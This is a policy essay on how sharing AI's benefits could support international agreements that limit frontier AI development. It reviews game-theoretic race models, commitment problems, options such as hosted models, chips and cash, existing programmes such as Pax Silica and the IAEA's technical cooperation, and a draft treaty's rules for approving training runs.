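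A success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' safety levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the level that is best for it given what the others pick.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, which matters more when enmity is high. It also risks spoiling a victory the team would have had anyway, which matters less when there are many teams and each was unlikely to win. With μ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

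| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Reducing enmity between teams always helps, though much less with five teams than with two. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce it, which is the simplest argument for benefit sharing.

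Inspections under an agreement would give rivals information about each other, which could increase or reduce the risks they take. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so it takes more risks if it learns that a rival is close behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) finds that states may also learn they are far apart and take fewer risks. In that model, public information is safer than having each state know only its own capability, except when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

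Stafford and Trager add that the danger in the older model comes from teams knowing exactly what they must do to outdo each other, which AI developers don't yet know. In that model, teams also choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a broken promise.

### Stafford and Trager's model of a deal

Stafford and Trager model two states, a leader and a laggard, that each decide in every period whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Each has some basic AI knowledge, counted in whole steps, and the leader starts some number of steps ahead. Research has a fixed probability of producing a new step, so a lucky laggard can overtake the leader. It also has a fixed probability of causing a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse, which harms both states no matter which one caused it.

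The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance between the states. Nobody knows how many steps away it is, and each discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being that breakthrough. From then on, the winner benefits in every period and the loser is harmed. Ordinary knowledge is also valuable. The states split the benefit of any step they both have, while the leader gets the whole benefit of a step that only it has.

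At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can give the other some of its knowledge. The recipient can use that knowledge without risking a failure, because the leader has already tested it.

Without a deal, both states may do research until one finds transformative AI, or the laggard may drop out once it falls far enough behind. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one step of older knowledge with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader withholds a step it owes, both states permanently return to competing.

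Both states can gain if the leader shares technology and the laggard stops its own research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and failures become rarer because only one state is experimenting. Stafford and Trager see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as this kind of trade. But the leader keeps the final discovery for itself, so the laggard agrees to lose the race in return for help along the way.

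### When the gap must be neither too small nor too large

A larger gap makes the laggard more interested in a deal, because it has less chance of winning, and the leader less interested, because it would probably win anyway. Whether the two can agree depends heavily on how much ordinary advances are worth.

If each advance brings little benefit, a large enough gap between the leader and the laggard prevents a race. A distant laggard may give up without any deal because research is no longer worthwhile. Or it may want to continue, but its failures would do so much harm that the leader prefers to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect and prove that it holds if and only if the benefit of each advance is below a certain threshold.

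Above that threshold, a laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is, and the leader won't share with one too distant to threaten it. A deal then requires a gap small enough to worry the leader but large enough that the laggard prefers free technology to its chance of winning. This "Goldilocks effect" occurs when all of the following are true:

- Research produces discoveries often enough.
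- The benefit of each ordinary advance is above the Hopeless Laggard threshold but not too high.
- Any one discovery is unlikely to be transformative AI.
- The difference between winning and losing the race is large enough.

If ordinary advances are worth too much, no gap works. Stafford and Trager found these conditions partly by computation, and they are sufficient but not necessary.

In one example, an ordinary advance is worth 0.9 per period, while the winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The laggard would break the agreement if the gap were one step, both would keep it if the gap were two, and the leader would break it if the gap were three or more.

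When the penalty for losing in the model falls from 4 to 1, there is no gap between the leader and the laggard at which both would accept the deal. The laggard would accept it however close it was to the leader, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share. This complicates the lesson from Armstrong and colleagues that lower stakes are safer. Reducing the penalty for losing should make racers more careful, but it can also remove the leader's reason to prevent the race.

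It is hard to apply the model to the United States and China because it doesn't specify how long a period lasts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a figure cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In the example, a state makes a discovery in 40% of periods, so a gap of two steps takes about five periods of research. The workable gap is about five months if a period is a month and about 15 months if it is a quarter, so negotiators can't use the model to judge whether a seven-month lag is too small, too large or about right.

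### Deals without full monitoring

So far, we have assumed that each state can see what the other does. Stafford and Trager also test a version in which the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. Openly using its secret discoveries would expose the laggard, and so would a failure. In some cases the laggard would still gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. In other cases it wouldn't gain, for instance when transformative AI is probably a long way off or failures are very damaging.

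In another version of the model, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one step of knowledge at regular intervals. An unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share. Because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, the deal can then collapse even though both sides were honest. The deal is still possible for some parameter values.

These results suggest that an agreement can survive with poor monitoring, but in each version only one side's behaviour is hidden. The results also depend on the risk that a failure will expose secret research, and a careful laboratory might never have a visible failure. Stafford and Trager respond that some laggards would comply even if nobody could catch them, because secret research costs money and they would receive the leader's technology anyway.

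*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each slow down or speed up while safety improves at a steady rate. If a company's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, a longer delay lets it build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Security measures that protect a laboratory from theft could have the same effect if they also hide its progress from rivals.

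### Why a promise to pay can fail

The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out, while keeping its own technology to itself. A toy example shows why the laggard may not accept. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Research costs each racer 10, and a race causes each side an expected loss of 5 from accidents. The laggard has a 20% chance of winning.

| | Laggard | Leader |
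| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected prize in a race | 20 | 80 |
| Cost of research | −10 | −10 |
| Expected accidents | −5 | −5 |
| Total from racing | 5 | 65 |
| Total if the laggard stays out, before any payment | 0 | 90 |

The leader gains 25 if the laggard stays out, and the laggard needs at least 5 to make up for not racing. Any payment between 5 and 25 would leave both better off.

Neither side can safely go first. If the leader pays first, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the laggard holds back first, the leader continues its research and pulls further ahead. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning falls to 5%. Racing would then be worth 5 − 15 = −10 to the laggard, so it would stay out even without being paid, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this races now, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

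Paying the laggard in instalments doesn't necessarily help. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard wants to leave just before the payments stop, so the leader wants to stop paying just before that, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. When discoveries are slow, the payments can last long enough for the deal to hold, and in some cases payment works where sharing technology doesn't.

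Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard able to compete. If the laggard's chance of winning stays at 20%, racing is still worth 5 to it, and the leader still has a reason to honour the deal.

The Goldilocks result about the size of the gap comes from repeated decisions and the continuing value of ordinary advances. The toy example leaves out both, so it doesn't produce that result. In the example, if the laggard would otherwise race, the most the leader would pay is 20 more than the least the laggard would accept, whatever the laggard's chance of winning.

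The commitment problem matters for AI because the leader can cut off API access, which makes it more like a payment than shared knowledge. The nuclear studies support help that keeps the recipient dependent, but a dependent country has less power to make the leader keep its promises. An agreement that relies on API access would need another way to hold the leader to the deal.

### Shrinking the prize, paying for restraint and buying time

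Benefit sharing could slow a race in several ways, which require different promises. One is to reduce the difference between winning and losing. Suppose that in the toy example the winner always gives the loser 20, even if the loser raced. The laggard gets 20 by staying out and 17 by racing, so it stays out. Any guaranteed share above 12.5 has this effect. Another way is to give the laggard a share only if it doesn't race. That share has to exceed just 5, but somebody has to check that the laggard is holding back, which isn't necessary with a guaranteed share. Both approaches depend on the winner still handing over the share after it has won.

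*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to companies, which would commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits from AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe needs to be for a mutual pause to be stable. When the winner takes everything and the states are nearly level, both may race even if they expect it to end in ruin.

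Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition for the prize. In the paper's scenario, three laboratories go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint interests, with about a 4% chance. Gan attributes an average of 65% of the difference between the race and the rule to competition for the prize, and the rest to each laboratory ignoring much of the danger its speed creates for the others. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the assumed risk is 25% instead, the prize explains 44% of the difference.

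Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule because none could get ahead. By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much by going faster.

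As Gan acknowledges, real laboratories would publish late and hold some things back. Foreign rivals and terrorists could also read what they published. Still, the AI Futures Project recommends something close to this in Plan A, its July 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Model weights would stay secure, but everyone could see nearly everything else that an AI researcher can see. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the idea because outsiders could check whether companies were following safety rules, but acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. *AI 2040 transparency plan* points out that total transparency means giving up SL5 protection for algorithmic secrets.

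Sharing could also help a leader keep its lead and use it for safety work. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could give competitors specialised AI for defence if they credibly promise not to steal model weights and to stop certain risky development. The United States could then slow its own project for safety research and testing without worrying that a rival was about to overtake it.

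That breathing space could be longer than the lead itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a follower six months behind takes a year to catch a leader that has stopped completely. The follower progresses mostly by absorbing ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. The year is another assumption from the AI Futures Project, so the example only illustrates how this could happen. The breathing space helps only if the leader uses it for safety, which Stafford and Trager's deal does not require.

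A leader that wants to spend years on safety research needs a large lead. But a large lead can also remove its reason to keep sharing benefits, because a laggard that is far behind poses less of a threat if it races.

### When sharing makes the race closer

Generous sharing could help a laggard catch up, which could make the leader take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If sharing halves the lead, it must also halve enmity to leave safety unchanged. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this problem by transferring only enough older knowledge to keep the gap constant, but a real agreement would have to measure the gap to know how much to transfer.

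*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that narrowing the gap between rivals can either raise or lower the danger. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the danger rises as the laggard catches up. But a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, because that is its only chance of winning. The paper compares this laggard to a runner who is slightly too far behind to win honestly. In that case, helping the laggard catch up reduces the danger.

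Their model also gives a reason for caution about sharing safety research. When a technology becomes safer, states may deploy a more powerful version that they had previously considered too risky, which can increase the total danger. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements do reduce the danger, and that point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile.

Sharing compute poses more risk to a mutual pause. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind the leader could catch up in 12 months if it secretly broke the pause. With as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

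### How secure weights change the race

Better security can also strengthen the incentive to race. If the loser can steal a copy of the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. In the toy example, a loser that expects to get 20 of the prize by theft is as well off as one guaranteed a share of 20, so the laggard prefers to wait. If the winner secures its weights, waiting is worth nothing and racing is worth 5, so the laggard again prefers to race.

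Security has the opposite effect on the leader, though. In Gan's model, the follower takes longer to catch up when ideas spread to it more slowly. A leader whose secrets are safe can therefore pause for longer without losing its lead, while one that expects to lose them may feel it has to use its advantage quickly. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

One reason for a nonproliferation agreement to introduce security and benefit sharing together is that a promised share of the benefits can replace what a rival would otherwise have hoped to steal, without giving more parties access to the model weights. But a government that accepts the promise has to trust that it will be kept, while stealing the weights requires no such trust.

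### Benefits may not outweigh the fear of domination

A government may care less about the money and medicine it would receive than about what a rival could do to it after winning the race. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient. If the United States wanted China to give up its most advanced AI research, it might have to offer military technology or a say in how the leading systems are used. Otherwise China could fear that the United States would break its word once it had developed more powerful AI, and might even attack American data centres to prevent that.

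Treaties, sanctions and money held in escrow can make a promise more believable. But they work by penalizing cheating, and a country with a decisive advantage might be able to cheat with almost no penalty. Other governments might refuse a deal just because they believe this could happen. Stafford and Trager's model stops when one side reaches transformative AI, so it can't show whether the winner would continue to share.

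Plan A is meant to prevent any country from winning the AI race. The United States and China would raise a common limit on AI capabilities, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that China would find an enforced tie attractive because it is currently behind. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and part of the wealth it produces.

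Even if two countries tied in AI, one could benefit from it much more than the other. Astral Codex Ten describes an American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two economies started at the same size, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years, and China would have reason to start racing again. Plan A would confine such growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so the agreement would have to cover much more than AI laboratories.

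Fear of a shared disaster might restrain the great powers where benefits can't. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high enough. They model companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Sharing benefits is more likely to persuade smaller countries to stay out of the race, since these countries have little chance of winning and so give up less. But for the same reason, they can't credibly threaten to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing.

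## What would be shared, with whom and on what conditions

An agreement needs benefits that are valuable enough to reward restraint but don't help the recipient build the AI it has agreed to forgo. Access to models that run on the leader's computers comes closest to meeting both conditions, along with money and help in using AI. But the leader can cut all of these off, so a country that gives up a serious AI programme will probably also want some control over the leader's AI. Governments already spread AI abroad in several ways, but none of the main programmes requires recipients to limit their own AI development.

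### Chips for Peace

Under O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems away from countries outside the agreement.

The common regulations would cover only risks of global catastrophe. Members would apply shared rules on whether and how a company could release a model with dangerous capabilities, and each government could treat other models as it liked. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing, so most AI businesses would be unaffected.

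Countries that gain the most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes that spread the gains, especially to poorer members. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to take the lead in saying what would attract them. He suggests subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash.

To keep high-risk AI from outsiders, members would require companies to guard their model weights. Members would also coordinate export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and could extend these controls to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

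Each commitment makes the others easier to keep. Safety rules cost money, and a country that adopts them could lose business to one with laxer rules. Export controls reduce this danger by denying chips to countries that refuse the rules. Benefit sharing compensates members for the cost of both. It also discourages cheating, because members that cheat could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

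O'Keefe warns that careless benefit sharing could undermine the rest of the agreement. A country might accept chips and model weights, then leave and keep them. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but don't reward it for defecting.

That is hard to achieve because the recipient has the opposite worry, that the leader will stop providing the benefits. The easier it is for the leader to take a benefit back, the less it reassures the recipient.

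### Seven things governments could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money made from AI. The table breaks these down further and adds safety research.

| Benefit | What the recipient gains | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it help build forbidden AI? |
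| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to hosted models | Use of AI without the cost of developing it | Yes, immediately | Somewhat, through distillation or help with AI research |
| Reserved computing capacity in the giver's data centres | A guaranteed supply for running or adapting models | Yes, immediately | Only if the giver fails to notice forbidden training |
| Chips | Its own data centres and control over its data | No, but it can stop sending replacements | Yes, a lot |
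| Weights of safe or defensive models | Permanent use, and freedom to adapt the model | No | Depends on the model and how easily someone can retrain it |
| Cash or a share of profits | Freedom to spend on whatever it needs most | Only future payments | Indirectly, if it can buy chips or hire researchers |
| Training of people | Lasting skills | No | Depends on the skills |
| Safety research | Safer AI and better ways to check others' claims | No | Little for verification and standards, more for some tests and shared computing |

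Hosted models offer large benefits at fairly small risk. The recipient avoids development costs of hundreds of millions of dollars, and the provider can monitor use, slow it down or restrict it to certain subjects. The provider can also refuse whole countries. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus from their services in January 2025. The main danger is that a model good at AI research could help its users develop a forbidden model. An agreement would have to block help with AI research, even though many ordinary customers want it.

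Many people would need more than a free account. In early 2025, a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access. For some governments, electricity and broadband may be worth more than a better model, and they do very little to help anyone train a frontier system. Dennis and colleagues recommend funding digital infrastructure without waiting for a wider agreement.

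A benefit also gives the recipient little reason to accept a bargain if it would get the benefit anyway. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish deliberate sharing from the spread of AI through markets. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering other countries models one to three generations behind the best. But the best open-weight models are only about four to eight months behind, so an older closed model may be no better than one that anyone can download. The offer is attractive only if companies stop publishing their most capable models, or if the leader shares something close to its best.

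A recipient has more freedom with reserved computing capacity than with a hosted model, because its engineers can adapt models to local languages or run their own software. The provider can still look for signs of large training runs and stop any it finds. But the recipient has to trust a foreign company with its data and accept some surveillance.

Chips are much riskier, even if the donor intends them only for running finished models. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about three days, and 1,000 would take about a month. A country that received enough chips to run AI in its hospitals and ministries could break the limit within days or weeks. Future chips might have built-in controls to prevent this, but Dennis and colleagues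 say such controls need substantial research.

Sharing model weights is safest when the model does one harmless job well, such as forecasting floods or reading medical scans. The label "defensive" is a less reliable sign that a model is safe to share, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. Still, a country may gain from sharing defences, because an attack or epidemic abroad can spread to its own territory. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space.

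Money is the most flexible benefit, and a recipient that can't buy restricted chips will find it hard to turn money into a frontier model. But it is difficult to get rich countries to pay. In 2023, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Companies' promises may be no more reliable. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

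A fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to member countries. Recipients would then own an asset and wouldn't have to rely on a yearly vote in a foreign parliament. But the country where the asset is held could freeze it, as Western governments did with roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

The benefits of training people also last, provided they stay in the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India remained there, so programmes may need to fund jobs as well as courses. As with nuclear assistance, the risk depends on what is taught. Teaching hospital staff to use AI carries little risk, but teaching engineers to run large training jobs gives them much of what a forbidden project would need.

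### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

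Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint AI safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judge that research on verification and work on common standards are safer than shared infrastructure and joint testing.

Verification researchers look for ways to confirm claims, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. This is unlikely to make the model more capable, because the developer already knows the answer. However, designing checks for chips may require engineers to reveal how their hardware works, and a dishonest partner could hide a flaw in the checks that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find such flaws.

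Standards mostly record what the participants already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI accident and what to report about it. They could even agree on how well developers should protect their model weights without describing their own defences. A shared security standard would directly help a nonproliferation agreement, since the theft of a model from one careless member can undermine the agreement for everyone. The main risk is political, because governments and companies often try to shape standards in their own favour.

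Joint testing can reveal more. To learn how dangerous a model is, testers try to get the best performance they can from it, and their techniques may also make a rival's models more useful. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks. Tests of biological or hacking ability can also reveal sensitive knowledge, and anyone building a dangerous model can aim for a good score on them. Rivals can avoid much of the risk by testing for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers.

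Shared computing clusters are risky for a simpler reason, which is that people can use them to build more capable AI.

These ratings are judgments based on reasoning and historical examples, so they may be wrong about particular projects. They still support starting with verification, which governments would also need before they could trust a larger deal. But safety research won't persuade many countries to join, because a country with no frontier developers has little use for better ways to control frontier models.

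### Protecting recipients from a political cut-off

An agreement could make benefits easy to withdraw after a violation but hard to withdraw for other reasons. One precedent is the reserve of low-enriched uranium for power reactors that the IAEA began storing in Kazakhstan in 2019. A member country can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails and it can't find another on the market. The country must also have IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material and be in good standing with the inspectors. The reserve makes a country less vulnerable to a hostile supplier without giving it an enrichment plant.

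An AI version could be a computing reserve in a neutral country, run by an international body and stocked with approved models. If a leading country cut off a member that had kept its promises, the member could switch to the reserve. An independent panel could decide whether a violation had occurred, and any penalty could start by cutting off access to the newest models, so that hospitals didn't suddenly lose software they relied on.

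This would give weaker protection than the uranium reserve, because fuel keeps for years but a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. The AI reserve would also need replacement chips, which come from the same few suppliers. Two rival providers might protect recipients better. If the United States and China both offered access under the same rules, neither could do as much damage by withdrawing it.

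### Why some countries may demand power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. The same technology can fall under either, depending on how much sharing it changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. Monitored access to a leading model is a benefit, but unmonitored access starts to become power. A few scientists invited to advise on safety tests have little influence, far less than a government that can veto a model's release. Even money can become power if the sums are large and the giver can't take them back.

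Most countries have no frontier AI programme. They would give up an option that they may never have been able to afford, so cheap AI, medicines and investment could be fair compensation. China would give up much more, because its own programme makes it harder for the United States to exclude or threaten it. No amount of cheap access to AI would give it the same protection.

China would want protection that still worked if the United States broke its word. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests giving China a say in the leading project. It also suggests a staged deal in which China would stop its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. This would preserve China's bargaining power, but the United States would have to be confident that it would notice a restart in time.

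NATO's nuclear arrangements are a partial precedent. West Germany could have built a bomb, and civilian reactors alone would have done little to ease its fear of a Soviet attack. It also had American security guarantees, American nuclear weapons on its territory and, from 1966, a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. It signed the NPT in 1969. But the United States kept control of the weapons, so West Germany had some influence over them rather than equal power, and the two countries were already allies. An arrangement between the United States and China would need to provide much more control, even though the two countries trust each other much less.

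Sharing power also creates risks. Every government with a say over a system may want to inspect it closely, which would give more people a chance to steal it. The United States might also have to give a say over very powerful technology to a government it considers repressive. For these reasons, power sharing makes the most sense for the one or two countries whose programmes could otherwise threaten the agreement.

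### Amodei's entente and the charge of leverage

Dario Amodei proposed a more openly political bargain in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by developing it quickly, securing its supply chain and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually its adversaries would be isolated enough to stop competing and accept the same offer.

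Amodei compares the entente's offer to Atoms for Peace. Recipients would agree to support a coalition whose members are building powerful AI as fast as they can, whereas members of Chips for Peace would agree to follow safety rules that apply to everyone, including the leaders.

Critics can reasonably call this leverage rather than sharing. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways benefit sharing can become coercive. A leading country could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could provide AI on good terms, wait until the recipient's economy and public services depend on it, then threaten to withdraw it.

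Any conditional benefit gives the provider some leverage, and a nonproliferation agreement can't work without conditions. Those conditions are much easier to justify when they also protect the recipient, as a rule against helping terrorists make biological weapons does. A requirement to use only American cloud services, or to vote with the United States at the UN, mainly serves the provider. It also matters whether the leaders accept comparable limits themselves, which the entente doesn't require.

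The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a different objection the same month. He argued that a race to build superintelligence would end in disaster whichever side won, because nobody knew how to control such a system. If he is right, the coalition would be offering to share the benefits of a technology likely to destroy its own members.

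The entente also seems least likely to persuade China, the country it most needs to persuade. China would have to stop competing just as the coalition gained military superiority, and then trust the coalition to keep sharing. A coalition of many democracies might be harder for one government to use for its own purposes than a purely American project, which makes its promises somewhat more credible. But Amodei's plan gives China no say in the coalition's decisions. O'Keefe, by contrast, leaves open whether non-democracies could join and thinks agreements may one day have to include countries with different ideologies.

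### What existing programmes ask in return

O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries think programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims. The agency's technical cooperation programme supplies equipment, training and expert advice, mostly for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. In the early 2020s the agency aimed to raise roughly €90 million a year for the programme's main fund, or around €600,000 for each of about 150 countries and territories. Members must pay their share of the inspection budget, but contributions to this fund are voluntary.

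In the 1990s, for example, the programme helped to eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, from the main island of Zanzibar by releasing males sterilised with radiation. This is close to an ideal benefit for a nonproliferation agreement because it helped farmers without helping anyone build a bomb. But projects this small can't have persuaded many governments to give up nuclear weapons.

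The programme also requires little restraint. Recipients must promise not to use the assistance for military purposes and accept safeguards where relevant, but they don't have to join the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel have all received help. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States considered sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007. But the IAEA can withdraw help. In 2007, its board suspended 22 aid projects in Iran after the Security Council imposed sanctions on the country.

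Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, looks more like the start of a technology club. The United States launched it in December 2025 to build a coalition that could compete with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan after a summit in June 2026. Critics complain that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

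In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of technologies behind the AI economy. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology. They don't promise a specific number of chips or level of access, and don't accept any limit on their own AI development.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which defines the technologies they want to protect and sets up five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The partners were Britain, Australia, Israel, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is political and creates no treaty obligations. If the signatories act on it, they will restrict what reaches outsiders but not what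 they build themselves. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, called the group an exclusive small circle that was politicising the supply chain.

Some people in partner countries don't see the investment as a benefit. Tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. A data centre uses local land and power, but much of its output may go to customers elsewhere. Such opposition is a reason to let recipients help design the benefits, as O'Keefe suggests, and to consult the public as well as the government.

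The American AI Exports Program is mainly a way to sell technology. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and the government can support chosen packages with loans and guarantees. The order's stated purpose was to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries. Exporters must follow US export controls, so buyers may have to keep the chips away from prohibited users. But buyers don't have to renounce frontier AI, and one with enough money could use the hardware to pursue it.

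Financing could make the programme more like benefit sharing by letting poorer countries afford the packages, but the financing would have to grow a lot from its starting level. Dennis and colleagues found that the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, about $2 million a year.

China presents its offer as an alternative to an exclusive club. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative made "shared benefits" one of three fundamental principles. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. In the proposal, China emphasised cooperation and help for developing countries, and didn't ask them to give up building advanced AI.

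Chinese companies' open-weight models come with even fewer conditions. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and adapt them, and neither the company nor the Chinese government can take them back. A government worried about dependence may prefer such a model to a better American one that it could lose access to in a diplomatic dispute.

This competition weakens any agreement that relies on American benefits alone. Countries have less reason to accept restrictions in exchange for hosted access when they can download a model only months behind the hosted one without restrictions. An agreement would therefore need either China to offer its most capable models on the same conditions or the other members to provide things that can't be downloaded, such as computing capacity, electricity and money.

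## Checking that members keep their promises

A country that provides others with computing capacity needs to know that nobody is using it to train a forbidden model, and the recipients need to know that the provider is keeping its own promises. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is a useful worked example of how governments could check both. Governments could already find and count large groups of chips. It is harder to check what the chips are doing, and harder still to check what researchers are doing.

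### What the draft limits and what it leaves alone

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and developers could carry out smaller runs freely. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

To get approval for a training run, a developer would give the agreement's inspectorate all its training code, an estimate of the FLOP the run would use, and supervised access to its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The inspectorate could also ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the copies looked dangerous.

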